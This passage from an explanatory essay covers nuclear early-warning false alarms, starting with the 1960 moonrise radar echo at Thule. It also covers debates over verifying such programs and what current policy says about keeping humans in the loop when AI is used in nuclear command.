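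The Air Force's 1957 requirement apparently did not mention the moon, which fits this account. Smith's claim that the designers had not predicted the echo is weaker, since radar engineers knew about lunar echoes. His argument still holds, because a fact can be well known in a field and still be missing from the rules that a particular machine follows.

Testing by simulation has the same weakness, because designers build the simulation from the same model. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article written with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, Henry Thompson applied this reasoning to expert systems, AI programs that follow rules taken from human specialists. His example was a billing program that correctly subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used, then sends a bill for £0.00 when the two are equal. The company can apologise and change the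 rule. Thompson argued that nobody should rely on automatic decisions where the possible circumstances are too varied to list in advance and the first serious mistake cannot be undone. He had in mind launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded.

The mistake at Thule could be undone, and engineers repaired the system. Routine operation had exposed the problem in less than a week. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Alan Borning (1987) observed that routine operation soon exposes problems like the rising moon. He was more worried about faults that appear only when both sides' nuclear forces are on high alert, because nobody can safely create those conditions for a test.

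### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected that Smith had drawn a conclusion about all programs from a problem that affects only some. Smith's argument works only if every program relies on an imperfect model of its subject, like a wind-tunnel model of an aircraft. But the subject of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is mathematics itself, which a specification can describe exactly. A description can also be true without being complete, as when someone correctly says that a jacket is red but doesn't mention its size or buttons.

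Ladkin also borrowed an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley, who criticised the theory that people perceive only ideas of objects and never the objects themselves. Berkeley argued that nobody could then check whether an idea resembled its object. Likewise, designers who knew the world only through models could not tell a good model from a bad one. Since they sometimes can, Ladkin concluded that they must have some direct knowledge of the world and that they can sometimes write it straight into a specification.

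Ladkin dealt with broken hardware and human error by adding conditions to the claim being proved. An engineer can prove that a system does its job "or the hardware is faulty", or that it does its job provided the operators do theirs. Ladkin found no similar way to handle a mistaken requirement, and he listed missile early warning among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that a system does what its users intend. He therefore refutes Smith's general claim but not Smith's verdict on BMEWS.

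Thule shows why the condition is so hard to meet. The computer received echoes, so even a faultless requirement, such as "raise an alarm only when missiles are approaching", would have left the designers to determine for themselves whether only missiles produce echoes of a certain kind. No proof about the computer could establish this, because it is a claim about what is in the sky.

### From written rules to learned ones

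BMEWS followed rules that people had written, whereas many current AI systems learn patterns from examples, so the comparison is only an analogy. *The Moonrise Problem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses Smith's example as a test case for learned systems. It accepts his argument about program verification, but suggests that a stronger proof is possible in principle, one showing that a warning system will very probably work even in situations its designers never imagined.

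The post imagines a future model that predicts many kinds of data together, including satellite images, radar readings and newspaper reports of Khrushchev's travels. The obvious way to turn it into a warning system is supervised learning, in which engineers label each example "attack" or "no attack" and train the model to predict the label. This would require examples of a modern nuclear attack. There are no real ones, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki would probably be misleading substitutes. Engineers would have to invent examples, and they would leave things out of them just as they leave things out of specifications.

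Training the system on examples would have helped with the moon, because a month of real peacetime recordings from Thule would have included several moonrises. But the designers would still have had to guess what an attack looked like, and any harmless event too rare to appear in the recordings would still have been new to the system.

The post proposes using a concept that the model has formed for itself. A model that predicts the world well probably contains some internal quantity, called a latent variable, that indicates whether a nuclear exchange has begun. Researchers would try to prove two things about it:

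- The variable belongs to a real pattern in the data. Any better model would have to agree with that pattern wherever it had already predicted correctly, as Einstein's theory of gravity agrees with Newton's under ordinary conditions.
- Many different systems, ideally including the human brain, would represent the variable separately from everything else. This would be a reason to think that the model's variable matches what people mean by nuclear war.

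This is a sketch of a proof, and the post acknowledges that the list may be incomplete. It also assumes that the model predicts raw data well in unfamiliar conditions, on the grounds that a model without this ability is probably not very dangerous. That may be reasonable for an AI system whose danger lies in its own capabilities, but it doesn't suit a warning system, which is dangerous when it misreads something unfamiliar.

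The post also concedes that a human concept can stop fitting the world, as "car" and "truck" would if manufacturers built every kind of vehicle in between. In such a case, the system should report an error and call in a human. One commenter adds that the relations between a model's variables may shift as it revises its concepts, so researchers would need a way to track what each variable means. This commenter also doubts that such variables are an objective feature of the system, and suspects that they are partly a way of describing it. Another argues that nobody can estimate the chance of a further moonrise problem, and asks when anyone would choose a machine over humans for this task.

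### Was it human judgement that worked?

The best-documented reason for doubting the 1960 alarm, the missing impact predictions, came from the machine itself, although Smith's remark that "common sense prevailed" suggests that people corrected it. The officers needed time to consider the missing predictions and, if they discussed it, Khrushchev's presence in New York, which no radar could have reported.

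Three later false alarms had different causes, but people recognised them in similar ways.

| Alarm | Cause | Evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960, NORAD | Radar echoes from the moon | No impact predictions; perhaps Khrushchev's visit to New York |
| 9 November 1979, NORAD | A simulated attack on the live displays | Other warning systems reported no launches |
| 3 June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon | A failed chip in a communications computer | NORAD had no sign of an attack; the displays disagreed |
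| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Only five missiles; nothing on ground radar |

Because of the 1979 display error, the White House received a report of 250 Soviet missiles and then one of 2,200. Borning attributes the error to an operator's mistake with a test tape. The National Security Archive disputes this and says that software for testing NORAD's computers got into the live display in a way nobody could reproduce. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

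The 1980 alarm began in a machine that sent NORAD's results to other headquarters. To test the lines, it constantly sent messages formatted like attack warnings but listing zero missiles. When a chip failed, random digits replaced some of the zeros, and the system had no standard check for such errors. SAC's officers saw a report of two missiles, then 200. They telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. According to Borning, the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, but about 100 bomber crews had already received orders to start their engines. The fault recurred three days later, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

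The Soviet alarm of 1983 most resembles the one at Thule, because in both cases a working sensor picked up a natural reflection. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, makes this comparison. The Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, but his monitors showed only five missiles. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that he knew the warning system was patchy. His reasons for judging the alarm false were sensible but not conclusive. An American first strike could have been small, and ground radar could not have detected missiles until they had risen above the horizon.

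In each case, people checked the alarm against evidence that the fault had not affected. Having people there would have helped little without that evidence and the time to consider it. Smith similarly wrote that a decision to annihilate Europe within seconds should cause unease whether a computer or a person makes it. He suggested negotiating treaties that slow the weapons down.

People did not always react calmly, either. In 1961, SAC moved its bombers because of a communications failure alone. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. The National Security Archive reports that Scott Sagan thought this confidence was misplaced. In his view, officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for weaknesses in the design of the command system.

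### Could AI have done better?

The strongest case for AI in early warning is that it could help compare evidence. AI systems can process large amounts of data quickly, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, explains how this might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. At Thule, a system that checked the echoes' Doppler shift and the moon's predicted position would have found strong evidence that the alarm was false. Faster processing could also leave people more of a missile's flight time to think and check the warning.

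Combining sensors helps more when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will give one in the same hour only once in a million hours. But if just 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, they will coincide about 11 times as often. Borning gives the example of a single cable fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama, which disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. BMEWS had a similar weakness, since satellites set off alarms at both Thule and Clear in 1961. A second station of the same design helped protect against a local fault, but the same kinds of object could set off false alarms at both.

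Combining data from several sensors would not have prevented the 1980 alarm, because the chip corrupted the messages after NORAD had analysed the sensor data. SAC discovered the problem by telephoning NORAD. In 1979, a program that combined sensor data might have made things worse if the simulation had supplied all of its inputs, because they would have agreed with one another.

An AI system that reduced everything to a single assessment might also hide useful contradictions, like the mismatch NORAD's officers noticed in 1960. Designers could reduce this risk by displaying the evidence from each sensor beside the combined result. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the Russian Forces blog, raises the related problem that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions.

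The time saved may not go to checking, either. Borning warned in 1987 that as computers merged more data under tighter deadlines, people would have less time to examine the results. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, similarly predicts that AI will improve warning but also speed up decisions and add new vulnerabilities. Attackers could exploit some of these. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, describes how they might feed false data into a warning system, or use deepfakes to impersonate superiors in the conference that assesses an alarm.

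AI might also be used to choose a response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational. But it also cites an argument that, in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI system programmed to assume that the other side was a rational actor might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

### What governments have promised

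American policy requires a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in the decision. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the two main official texts. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that a person would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. A senior defence official repeated the general commitment to The Washington Post in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

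In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China also agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two American specialists, treats this agreement as only a starting point. SIPRI finds that governments have not agreed on what "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control" means, and that many national positions remain vague.

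The US military plans to use more AI in the systems that inform commanders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI analysing the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and control into the same network. Cotton says in his statement that his command will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

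A promise that only humans will decide on a launch would not have prevented the moon alarm. BMEWS could not launch anything, but it gave wrong information to people who had a say in that decision. Cotton's wording goes further than the understanding with China because it also covers actions that inform the President. But it does not specify how much time people must have or what independent evidence they must see.

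Several recent studies identify this as the main gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), an American non-profit, interviewed 32 experts for a study prompted by concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes the underlying information unreliable. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

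A more specific safeguard is to confirm an attack with a second, independent type of sensor, as NORAD's procedures already called for in the 1980s. Borning also describes a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, to withhold authority for any nuclear response for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. That would have left plenty of time to identify the moon, but the command system would have had to survive a real attack for a full day, and Borning was not sure that the American one could.
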